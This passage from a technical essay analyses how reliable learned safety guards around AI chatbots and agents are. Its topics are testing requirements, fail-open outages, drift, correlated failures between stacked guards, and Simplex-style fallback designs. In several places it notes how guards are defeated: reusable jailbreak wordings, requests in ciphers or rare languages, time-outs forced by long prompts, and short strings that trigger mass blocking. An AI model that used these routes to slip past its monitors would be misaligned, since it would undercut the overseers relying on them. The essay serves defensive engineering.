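where $\delta$ measures how different the two situations look to the guard. To find it, take any set of possible observations and compare how likely the guard is to see something from that set in each situation. $\delta$ is the largest difference that any such set gives. If they always look identical, $\delta$ is 0, and if the guard can always tell them apart, it is 1.

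The guard decides from what it observes, so its probability of admitting the owner can exceed its probability of admitting the impostor by at most $\delta$. It admits the owner with probability $1-\beta$, so $1-\beta \le \alpha + \delta$, which proves the bound.

If the impostor knows the owner's ID and writes just as she would, $\delta$ is 0. A guard that refuses only 10% of owners must then admit at least 90% of such impostors. The airline could also send a code to the phone number on file. If 98% of owners and 3% of impostors manage to enter it, and the guard has no other useful information, $\delta$ is 0.95 and the two error rates must add up to at least 5%. A rule that requires only the code achieves this minimum, because it refuses 2% of owners and admits 3% of impostors.

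The bound applies to every kind of guard, so replacing a rule with a large language model can't get around it. Asking more questions helps only if the owner and the impostor tend to answer differently.

An operator can still avoid deciding between the two. The airline could keep most impostors from reaching that step, for instance by offering cancellations only to customers who have logged in. It could respond in a way that is acceptable in both situations, such as sending a confirmation link to the email address on file. Or it could pass the request to a clerk who has other ways to check.

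### How much testing a claim needs

Most learned guards come with test results instead of proofs, so the strength of a safety claim depends on the number of tests. Suppose a guard fails with probability $p$ on each trial, independently. The probability of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

If $n$ trials produce no failures, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about $3/n$. If the true rate were higher, $n$ trials without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time.

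Only forbidden items count as trials for the miss rate. These are rare in live traffic, so collecting enough of them there can take a very long time. The last column assumes 100 harmful requests per million, as in the earlier example.

| Claimed miss rate | Harmful items needed, with no misses | Live requests that contain that many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 3 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 30 million |
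| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 3 billion |

With a single miss, the number of items a tester needs to support a rate of 1 in 1,000 rises to about 4,700. In live traffic, someone also has to find the harmful requests, including those the guard let through, among all the others.

None of Trajectory Labs' 720 attacks on auto mode succeeded. By the same calculation, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, which is higher than the rate without the guard.

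Testers usually write or generate harmful items, which is much faster than waiting for them to arrive. But the calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the items the guard will receive in use. If a program makes 3,000 prompts by rewording 30 attacks, they may provide little more evidence than the 30 originals.

Attackers break the assumption on purpose. A guard that misses 1 in 10,000 wordings of a harmful request has a 74% chance of passing 3,000 random trials without a miss. But an attacker who finds one wording that works can reuse it and share it, and the guard will then fail every time. Random tests are therefore weak evidence of how well a guard resists someone who is searching for a failure. Tests in which skilled people search for failures are more informative, but nobody can use them to calculate a failure rate for future attackers.

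Traffic also changes. A test that matched the airline's customers in March may not match them in July if the airline has since started flying to a new country. Replacing the chatbot changes the answers a guard has to check, and WildGuard's calibration depended heavily on which model wrote them.

Retraining the guard weakens the evidence further, because the new version can miss items that the old one caught. If a guard fails on trial 2,000 and its developer retrains it, the count has to restart from zero. The tester also needs new items, because a guard retrained on its mistakes will probably do better on the old items than on live traffic.

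### When the guard doesn't answer

A learned guard is usually a separate service, and it can crash, run out of capacity or take too long. The surrounding software then has to either let the request through (failing open) or block it (failing closed).

Microsoft runs trained classifiers on the prompts and answers of the OpenAI models it hosts. Its *Content filtering overview* describes a filter that fails open. If the filter is down or doesn't finish in time, the request still completes, without filtering. The response has the same status code as any other successful response, so a developer can detect the problem only by looking for an error message in the filter results. Microsoft recommends that developers check for this message, and an application that doesn't will show users unfiltered text when the filter fails, without anyone noticing.

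If a guard misses a share $m$ of harmful items when it is running and is unavailable for a share $u$ of them, failing open raises the overall miss rate to

$$m + (1-m)u.$$

If a guard with a 5% miss rate is unavailable 0.1% of the time, the total miss rate rises only to 5.1%. For a guard that misses 0.01%, the same outages raise the total to 0.11%, eleven times the original rate. The total can be higher still if an attacker can cause a time-out, for example with a very long prompt.

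Failing closed avoids these misses but makes the service less reliable. If the chatbot and its guard are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, customers get an answer at most 99.8% of the time. tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, a blog post on running guards, points out that operators often give a guard less computing capacity than the model it protects, so the guard is the first to slow down when traffic rises. The outages would then come when demand is highest.

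An attacker can also exploit a system that blocks too readily. According to tianpan.co, researchers found strings of about 30 characters that made Llama Guard 3 block more than 97% of the requests that contained them. Anyone able to insert such a string into a template shared by all users could shut down the service without getting any harmful text past the guard.

The better choice depends on what the guard protects. The airline could block cancellations while its guard is down and still answer questions about the timetable. It could also switch to a simpler check, such as a word list, during an outage. tianpan.co suggests that many teams never make this choice themselves and leave it to whoever writes the error-handling code.

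### Silent updates and drift

A company that uses another company's guard may not know when the guard changes. In January 2026, a developer at LG Electronics reported on Microsoft's support forum that some requests had started to pass the content filter although nobody had changed its settings (Lee, 2026, *Content Filter Severity Downgrade*). One request asked for the latest news about information technology. The filter had previously blocked it as highly violent but now rated its severity as low.

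This looks more like a corrected false alarm than a new miss. In its published reply, Microsoft says its staff supplied filter settings that blocked sensitive prompts and that the customer considered the case resolved. It doesn't say whether the filter itself had changed. The case is weak evidence of a silent update, but it shows how hard it is for a customer to find out whether a filter has changed.

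Guards can also become less accurate without any update because the traffic changes, which engineers call drift. Monitoring the share of requests that the guard blocks will usually reveal a rise in false alarms, but it may not reveal a rise in misses. In the earlier example, the guard raised about 5,095 alarms per million requests. If it started to miss half of the harmful requests instead of 5%, that number would fall by only 45. It typically varies by about 70 from one million requests to the next by chance alone.

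Reading a sample of the requests that the guard let through doesn't help much either, because only about 1 in 200,000 is harmful. An operator can instead run the guard regularly on a fixed set of harmful items. With 1,000 items, a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 10% would produce about 100 misses instead of 50, which is too large a difference to be chance. The set should also include harmless items that are easy to mistake for harmful ones. A fixed set detects changes in the guard but not in the traffic, so the operator has to keep adding recent examples.

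Before switching to a new version, an operator can run it alongside the old one on live traffic without letting it block anything. People then need to read only the items on which the two versions disagree. This comparison can't reveal harmful requests that both versions miss, and it works only if the provider lets customers keep using the old version for a while.

### What safety authorities ask for

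CISA and its partner agencies have published guidance on AI for operators of operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as dams and water treatment plants. The guidance covers functional safety as well as cybersecurity. The agencies advise that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, partly because such models are unreliable and tend to make up plausible but false information.

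The agencies accept some learned models in such plants. Their examples include small predictive models that run on local controllers and detect anomalies. But they say operators should know when a model is likely to fail, and should set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant returns to a non-AI system. Operators should also record the model's inputs and outputs, plan for new kinds of failure, and avoid letting a model control equipment without a person involved. This guidance is voluntary. The agencies also note that AI systems may not meet the safety standards such plants require, and that international technical standards for AI are mostly meant for ordinary information technology.

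Aviation authorities are writing more detailed rules. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, summarised its approach for a conference of aviation authorities in September. A developer has to declare the conditions in which a learned system will operate and provide evidence that it works safely in them. The evidence should cover abnormal and extreme conditions as well as normal ones. Because a model's behaviour depends on its training data, the developer also has to show how it selected and labelled that data. After deployment, someone has to track versions and watch for drift.

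EASA adjusts these demands to how much people rely on the system. A tool may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on its outputs in a safety-related activity without such verification, EASA wants the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk. By that standard, a learned guard whose decision on a dangerous action is final would need much stronger evidence than one whose decisions a separate check confirms. EASA also says that people overseeing the system need a realistic role, training and a way to override it, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

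Much of this is still provisional. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June 2026, EASA released draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate with no human user present. Comments were due by August 12.

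Developers may still find it hard to turn these objectives into evidence. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA's framework for giving little guidance on deriving a neural network's requirements from assumptions about the whole system. For an aircraft camera that detects runways, for example, a developer would have to translate "operates in daylight" into the range of images the network must handle.

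*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 assessment by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. By its account, the commission expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety, and lists distribution shift, rare inputs and the difficulty of knowing the right answer in a test as problems for learned models. Grosvenor and colleagues work for a company that built a system in which rules and physics models check a learned model's proposals. Their abstract claims that nuclear, aviation and national-security guidance "now requires this pattern". But the sources they list include a proposed rule, concept papers and an unfinished standard, and they acknowledge that these don't form a single certification regime, so "recommends" would be closer to the evidence.

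## Whether several guards fail together

An operator who can't make one guard reliable enough may add a second. Suppose each guard misses one harmful request in a thousand. If the guards fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the other misses too, we can multiply the two rates and the pair misses one in a million. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, warn against this calculation for pairs of safety programs. If both guards always missed the same requests, the pair would still miss one in a thousand. The true rate could lie anywhere between these two figures, or even below one in a million, so the operator needs evidence of how often the guards fail together.

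### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers met this problem long before there were guard models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately. All the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's output. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such versions fail independently. (This is the same Leveson who later investigated the Therac-25.)

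Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that uses simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

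Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight failed together. Independent failures would have produced about 127 inputs with shared failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reworks the figures. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

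Some of the students had made the same mistakes. For example, the program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. The mistake made one version fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first version also failed on all 37. In a questionnaire, the students also gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest.

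Knight and Leveson caution that they tested only one problem, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines. They say N-version programming may still improve reliability, though by less than it would if the versions failed independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They gave the original specification to 23 models from several companies and had each write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. At least two of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Changing the language made little difference. Within each language, Shape of Code counted 426 shared failures for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust.

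Ron and colleagues also calculated how often every possible group of three programs would fail under majority voting. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been about 0.3. Of the 17,296 groups, 11,844 never failed, while the other 5,452 averaged about 416 failures each, more than the average single program. Voting helped a great deal unless two of the three programs shared a bug and outvoted the third.

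Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, but Knight and Leveson thought none of the shared faults they examined came from ambiguity. A written policy is a guard's specification, and most policies are far vaguer than a geometry problem. If a policy leaves a case open, as the airline's does with the herbal treat for a dog, two guards could easily misread it in the same way.

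### Why separately built systems fail on the same cases

Theorists explain shared failures by differences in difficulty. Eckhardt and Lee proposed the first such model in 1985, and Littlewood and Miller generalised it in 1989. For each possible input $x$, let $\theta_A(x)$ be the probability that a guard developed in a certain way, $A$, misses it. $\theta_B(x)$ is the same for a second guard, developed in way $B$. The two developers work separately, so on any *particular* input the misses are independent, and both guards miss it with probability $\theta_A(x)\,\theta_B(x)$. Averaging over all harmful inputs gives

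$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_A\,p_B + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B),$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the guards' overall miss rates. The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for one guard tend to be hard for the other.

Suppose 90% of harmful requests are easy to recognise and 10% are hard, and each guard misses 1% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones.

| Harmful requests | Share of total | Missed by one guard | Missed by both |
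|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| All | 100% | 5.9% | 2.5% |

Multiplying 5.9% by 5.9% gives 0.35%, but the pair misses 2.5%, seven times as many. The covariance accounts for the difference of about 2.2 percentage points. About 85% of the first guard's misses are hard requests, and the second guard misses half of those. The second guard therefore misses about 43% of all the requests the first one misses. A third guard of the same kind would reduce the joint miss rate to about 1.25%, and each further guard would roughly halve it again.

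An attacker who knows which requests are hard will send only those, and both guards will miss a quarter of them even before the attacker retries.

The covariance can also be negative. Suppose one guard misses half of all requests in Swahili, the other misses half of all requests written in a cipher, and each misses 1% of everything else. If Swahili and ciphers each make up 10% of the harmful requests, each guard misses 5.9%, but the pair misses only 0.11%, compared with 0.35% if their failures were independent. Two guards with different weaknesses can therefore miss far fewer requests together than two equally accurate guards that fail on the same kinds of requests.

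### Shared errors between language models

Two studies from 2025 measured how often language models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
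|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more, even when from different companies. Kim and colleagues found similar patterns when 20 models rated how well the CV matched the job description in 1,800 pairs. Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

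These numbers don't transfer directly to guards. A guard usually has only two possible verdicts, so when two guards are both wrong about an item, they give the same verdict. Kim and colleagues' main measure leaves out how often both are wrong about the same item, which is what matters for guards. They also acknowledge that some wrong answers are more plausible than others, which could make models agree without sharing any particular flaw.

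Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA that comes closer to the question about guards. It compares how often two models agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

A value of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent ones would, and 1 means complete agreement. If two guards are each right 90% of the time, independent errors would make both right or both wrong on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of items. If they are in fact both right or both wrong on 91%, $\kappa$ is $0.09/0.18 = 0.5$. They are then wrong together on 5.5% of the items instead of 1%. (The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every answer.)

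Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions. The judges did not see the correct answers. This is close to what a guard does when it checks another model's output. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model as correct and 67% of those from a Llama model. When the same two models took the questions as multiple choice, the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%.

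In a second analysis, of 130 models, Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The questions' difficulty explained little of the trend. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the trend may not have continued. Both studies also rely mostly on multiple-choice questions, which have little in common with a jailbreak.

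A vote among models can give false reassurance. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), groups of three models answered clinical questions, and on average all three gave the same wrong answer to about 6% of them. A hospital that sent doctors only the questions on which the models disagreed would miss these errors.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) tests seven jailbreak defences around one open model, including two text filters, a safety classifier and two probes. In all fifteen pairs that the researchers could measure, the two defences tended to fail together, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.75. The invented example with easy and hard requests has a correlation of 0.39, which falls within this range. For two guards that each miss 5.9%, correlations in this range would mean joint miss rates of about 2.0% to 4.5%.

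When the researchers compared only requests of similar difficulty, almost all the correlation disappeared, as the difficulty models predict. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that even two probes reading the same network failed together only slightly more often than its baseline predicted. But an operator whose two guards both miss a request suffers the same loss whether the request was difficult or the guards share a flaw.

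### A guard from the same family as the model it guards

Developers often build a guard from the model it protects, or from a closely related one, because they already have the model and know how to train it. The formula for joint misses applies here too, with $\theta_A(x)$ as the probability that the guarded model complies with a harmful request. Harm gets through only if the model complies and the guard fails to block it. If both learned from the same text, a request in a language or cipher that neither handles well may get past both.

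A guard can also inherit behavior from its base model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that two guards occasionally answered harmful prompts instead of classifying them, as the chat models they were built on would have done.

Choosing a guard from another company probably helps, but only modestly. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, sharing a developer raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by another 8. Typical pairs that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time, three times the rate for random guesses.

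Guards from different companies may still be trained on the same data. Two guards that learned from the same model's labels can share its errors. Labelling by vote doesn't solve this, because the voters can share errors too. Knight and Leveson criticise earlier experiments that counted an output as correct whenever two programs agreed, because that hides any fault the programs share.

A guard can still be very useful when it is related to the model it protects. Anthropic fine-tuned its 2025 guards from one of its own Claude models, and they stopped most of the jailbreak attempts that got past the guarded model's safety training. A guard trained to classify harmful requests evidently doesn't share all the weaknesses of a related model trained to answer questions.

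An operator can measure how often two guards fail together by running both on the same harmful items and counting the ones that both miss. Separately published miss rates don't show this. In the example with easy and hard requests, both guards would miss about 25 of 1,000 items, compared with three or four if they failed independently. That difference is easy to see in a fairly small test.

### A second channel that may have no faults

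Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying is justified. For one of the two systems, engineers must estimate the probability that it can fail at all, rather than how often it fails.

The idea came from the two protection systems of the Sizewell B reactor, either of which can shut it down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much code was free of faults, so the assessors required a probability of failure on demand of no more than one in a thousand. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. Littlewood and Rushby, one of whom worked on the assessment problem in the early 1990s, suggest that engineers might have claimed that it had no design faults at all. (They offer this as an argument that the assessors could have used, and don't say that anyone did.)

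Call the complex system channel A and the simple one channel B. Let $p_A$ be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and $q_B$ the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Then

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \times q_B.$$

The proof has four steps:

1. Either channel can shut down the reactor, so the system fails only if both channels fail.
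2. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
3. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails *and* B is imperfect.
4. Whether B is imperfect doesn't depend on which demand arrives. If $p_A$ and $q_B$ are known, learning that B has a fault somewhere says nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The two events are therefore independent, and their probabilities multiply.

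Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) illustrate the last step with two urns in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. One urn contains every demand that might arise, and the other contains every program that the developers of B might have written. Nobody would expect the draw from one to affect the draw from the other.

Difficult demands make an imperfect B more likely to fail when A does, but the third step already assumes that B, if imperfect, always fails when A does. Such demands therefore don't undermine this argument as they do for two ordinary guards.

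If A fails once in a thousand demands and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the bound is one in 100,000. This figure averages over the engineers' uncertainty about whether B is perfect. There is a 99% chance that the system never fails from these causes, and a 1% chance that it is no better than A alone for as long as it runs.

The bound can also help against attackers. Suppose A is a learned guard and someone finds a wording that always gets past it. For that attack $p_A$ is 1, but the bound is still $q_B$.

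### Uncertainty about both numbers

Nobody knows $p_A$ or $q_B$ exactly, and a reason to doubt one estimate can be a reason to doubt the other. If A fails in a test, assessors may suspect that its developers misunderstood what the system was supposed to do, in which case B's developers may have misunderstood it too. The assessors then can't simply multiply their best estimates of the two numbers, because when one is worse than expected, the other tends to be too.

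Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability $C$ that some common cause defeats both channels at once. The assessors' bound becomes approximately

$$C + P_A P_B,$$

where $P_A$ is their probability that A fails and $P_B$ their probability that B is imperfect. In their example $C$ is $10^{-5}$, $P_A$ is $10^{-3}$ and $P_B$ is $10^{-2}$. The total is $2 \times 10^{-5}$, half of it from common causes. If the assessors improved both $P_A$ and $P_B$ to $10^{-4}$, their product would be only $10^{-8}$, but the total would still be slightly above $10^{-5}$. Better channels can't compensate for a mistake that affects both.

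Another method, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, needs no estimate of $C$. Suppose the assessors are 95% confident that $p_A$ is below $10^{-4}$ and 90% confident that $q_B$ is below $10^{-4}$. The probability that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 5% + 10% = 15%, so they can be at least 85% confident that the failure probability is below $10^{-8}$. Littlewood and Rushby summarise the rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". The method gives only a level of confidence and doesn't limit how high the failure probability could be if either belief is wrong.

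An incident on an Airbus A340 in 2005 shows how safeguards can fail from a common cause. Two computers controlled the pumping of fuel between tanks, and the one judged healthier sent the commands. Both had known faults, and the chosen one was unable to transmit. Two engines ran out of fuel in flight while other tanks still held plenty. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system used its output only if both computers had failed completely. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. The monitor couldn't help because the designers had used the same mistaken idea of a healthy computer both to choose which computer sent commands and to decide when the warning system should use the monitor.

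"Perfect" therefore has to mean that the whole channel, including its sensors and the facts it receives, never causes the dangerous failure in question. This is a stronger claim than saying the channel meets its specification. At the airline, a flawless comparison of two IDs doesn't make a perfect guard if an impostor can type in the owner's ID. Both channels must also be able to stop the same harm, so a rule on cancellations can't back up a guard that checks the chatbot for dangerous advice.

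### Whether a learned guard could qualify

A learned guard that reads free text is a poor candidate for channel B. Littlewood and Rushby say that a single failure during final testing invalidates the claim of perfection, and that the developer must then replace the whole channel. All ten systems in Hu's comparison missed some harmful items, as did the guards that Anthropic tested. For such a guard $q_B$ is 1. The bound is then $p_A$, so adding the second guard does not lower it, even though that guard may stop many attacks in practice.

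Passing every test would not be enough to show that a new guard is perfect. Zhao and colleagues point out that a program with a long run without failures could be perfect, or could just fail very rarely. Under the most cautious assumptions, even an endless run of successful tests doesn't increase confidence that the program is perfect. The other evidence for perfection usually comes from analysis, such as a proof that the program satisfies a formal specification. A guard against "harmful advice" has no such specification, and its behaviour depends on billions of weights.

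Zhao and colleagues propose a weaker standard, which they call quasi-perfection. A channel qualifies if its failure rate is below some value $\varepsilon$ that is small enough to make any failure in its lifetime unlikely. The bound then becomes

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le \varepsilon(1 - q_B) + p_A q_B,$$

where $q_B$ is now the probability that B doesn't meet this standard. A reactor's protection system might face two demands a year for 50 years. To have a 99% chance of handling all 100 correctly, it needs an $\varepsilon$ of about one in 10,000.

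A busy chatbot's guard has to act far more often. If it receives 100 harmful requests a day, it needs a miss rate below one in 3.6 million to have a 99% chance of going a year without a miss. Showing that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 11 million representative harmful requests without a miss.

A very small learned model could be simple enough to qualify. A model that takes ten yes-or-no facts as input has only 1,024 possible inputs, so an engineer can check its answer to every one. But the engineer could then replace the model with a table of those answers. The claim would also depend on whether the ten facts were correct, and if a language model extracts them from a conversation, the channel as a whole is no longer simple.

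### False alarms add up

Each guard in a stack can also block harmless requests. If any one of $n$ guards can block a request, and each blocks a share $f$ of the harmless ones independently, the stack blocks

$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

If their errors were independent, five guards that each have a 10% false alarm rate would together block $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%, of harmless requests. This figure would fall to 10% if all five raised false alarms on the same requests, and rise to 50% if their false alarms never overlapped. An operator would ideally want guards that raise false alarms on the same harmless requests but miss different harmful ones, but similar guards are likely to share both kinds of error.

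An operator can instead block an item only when several guards flag it. A two-stage cascade works this way because both stages must flag an item, although developers build cascades mainly to save computation. The table compares these policies for five guards. The misses are based on the earlier mix of easy and hard requests, and the false alarms are assumed to be independent.

| Guards that must object | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
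|---|---|---|
| One guard used alone | 5.9% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 0.3% | 41% |
| Any two of five | 1.9% | 8% |
| Any three of five | 5.0% | 0.9% |

A majority vote almost eliminates the false alarms but barely reduces the misses, because half of the hard requests get past at least three of the five guards. Requiring two objections looks best here, since it improves on a single guard in both columns. But if the same alarming-sounding questions tend to set off several guards, the false alarm rates in the last two rows will be higher, and that advantage could disappear.

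A fair test compares a stack of guards with a single guard at the same overall false alarm rate. If any of five independent guards can block a request and the overall false alarm rate must stay at 10%, each guard can block only about 2% of harmless requests. The operator would have to raise every guard's threshold, and each guard would then miss more harmful requests. A single guard with a lower threshold may catch as many harmful requests as the stack with a fifth of the computation.

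## Designs that combine rules and learned models

Rules and learned models have different weaknesses, so engineers can also give them different jobs instead of having both perform the same check. A small verified program can supervise a learned controller and take over when the controller starts to behave unsafely. A learned model can extract facts from a text and pass them to a rule engine. Or rules can decide the cases they can and leave the rest to a model.

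### A simple controller that can take over

The Simplex architecture comes from control engineering, where it let engineers try new controllers on machines whose failure would be dangerous. It has three parts. A complex controller performs well and runs the machine most of the time, but its safety can't be guaranteed. A safe controller is simple enough to analyse and may do little more than stop the machine. A monitor switches control of the motors between the two.

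Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two systems of this kind with neural networks as the complex controllers. In one, a small network balances a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. Four numbers describe its state: two angles and the speeds at which they change. Let $x$ be the list of these numbers, measured from the balanced position. The researchers used the pendulum's equations of motion to find a matrix $P$ such that the safe controller should be able to recover the pendulum from any state with

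$$x^\top P x < 1.$$

The monitor calculates this quantity every 2 milliseconds. A value near 0 means that the pendulum is balanced, and a value near 1 means that it is approaching the limit of what the safe controller can correct. At 1, the monitor disconnects the network. It reconnects the network only when the value falls below 0.1, so that control doesn't keep switching between the two. The monitor also checks whether the network's commands are arriving on time. When the researchers gave the pendulum a hard push, the network drove it towards instability, but the safe controller took over and restored its balance.

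As with the gate that Wan and colleagues describe, the argument for safety doesn't depend on how good the network is. But the monitor has to act while recovery is still possible. A vehicle that travels at 3 metres per second and can brake at 3 metres per second squared needs $3^2/(2 \times 3) = 1.5$ metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the vehicle can travel another 0.3 metres between checks, so the monitor has to start braking 1.8 metres from an obstacle. It must account for where the vehicle will be at the next check as well as where it is now.

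Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee for the pendulum requires this kind of prediction. They left it out because the computer had little spare processing time, they had set a conservative limit, and the problem never arose in their experiments. The pendulum therefore performed well in tests but lacks the theoretical guarantee.

Their other system is a small rover that a neural network steers along a corridor. The monitor uses distances from a laser scanner. As an obstacle gets closer, the monitor caps the rover's speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1, and finally orders a stop, after which a person has to approve the restart. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds, the time between two scans. When they simulated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor slowed the rover near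 the walls, and the rover finished the course. The monitor runs in an isolated part of the computer without internet access, so an attacker who takes over the part that runs the network shouldn't be able to change the monitor.

The rover is less well protected against hitting the side walls. The corridor is only about two metres wide, so large safety zones at the sides would have caused many needless stops. The researchers kept these zones small, partly because the network can't command more than 1 metre per second. Safety therefore depends on the network, the component the monitor is meant to guard against. The simulated attack removed that speed limit, and one successful run at the higher speed doesn't show that the side zones are wide enough.

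### Shielding a system while it learns

Shielding applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. A shield removes unsafe actions before the program chooses, or replaces an unsafe choice. It can therefore protect the system during training, when the program is still trying actions more or less at random.

Engineers compute a classic shield in advance from a model of the environment. They first mark every state that breaks the safety rule. They then mark every state where no action by the program is guaranteed to avoid the marked states, and repeat this step until they find no new states to mark. The shield allows only actions that can't lead to a marked state.

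Suppose a warehouse robot uses one unit of charge per metre and must never run out of charge away from its charger. It is 2 metres from the charger with 5 units left. If it goes one metre further, it will have 4 units and need 3 to return, so the shield allows the move. Another metre would leave it 4 metres from the charger with only 3 units, too few to return, so the shield blocks that move.

This guarantee is exact only for the robot as modelled. If the real battery has aged and each metre now takes 1.5 units, the move that the shield allows strands the robot 3 metres away with 3.5 units left, when it needs 4.5 to return. Each quantity added to the model also multiplies the number of states, which makes a complete calculation impractical for many real systems.

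### Text systems and learned fallbacks

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) also recommends Simplex for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models. Simplex is harder to apply to a chatbot. The pendulum's monitor works because equations describe how the pendulum moves, and a single number shows how close it is to the point of no return. No such equations exist for a conversation, and the software can't take back a message the customer has read. Refusing to answer is the usual fallback, but it can do harm, for example when a parent whose child has just swallowed some tablets needs to know which dose is dangerous.

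Engineers can build a clear fallback for some of an agent's actions. For example, an airline's booking software can group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If a guard stops the agent halfway through a rebooking, the customer keeps the old ticket. This works for changes in the airline's own database, but not for an email or payment that has already gone out.

Another approach is to train a model to find a way out of trouble. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built a guard called ReGuard that predicts the consequences of an action and can substitute a safer one. It learns to estimate a value for each situation $z$:

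$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t).$$

Here $\ell(s_t)$ is the margin of safety at time $t$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. For each strategy $\pi$, the formula takes the smallest margin the strategy ever reaches, and $V$ is the largest of these. If $V$ is negative, every strategy eventually fails. A shield would mark the states where $V$ is negative, but ReGuard learns to recognise them from text descriptions of simulated runs instead of calculating them exactly.

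In one simulation, a shopping cart held seven items worth \$469.89, and the agent could remove five of them before checkout to stay within a \$50 budget. An unguarded agent used two of its five removals on items that cost \$14.47 and \$23.95, and checked out at \$118.98. No single removal was a violation, but after removing those two cheap items the agent could no longer reach the budget. ReGuard kept only the items that cost \$23.95 and \$16.99, and finished at \$40.94. Over eight starting carts, ReGuard succeeded with seven and the unguarded agent with five, but eight carts are too few to show a reliable difference.

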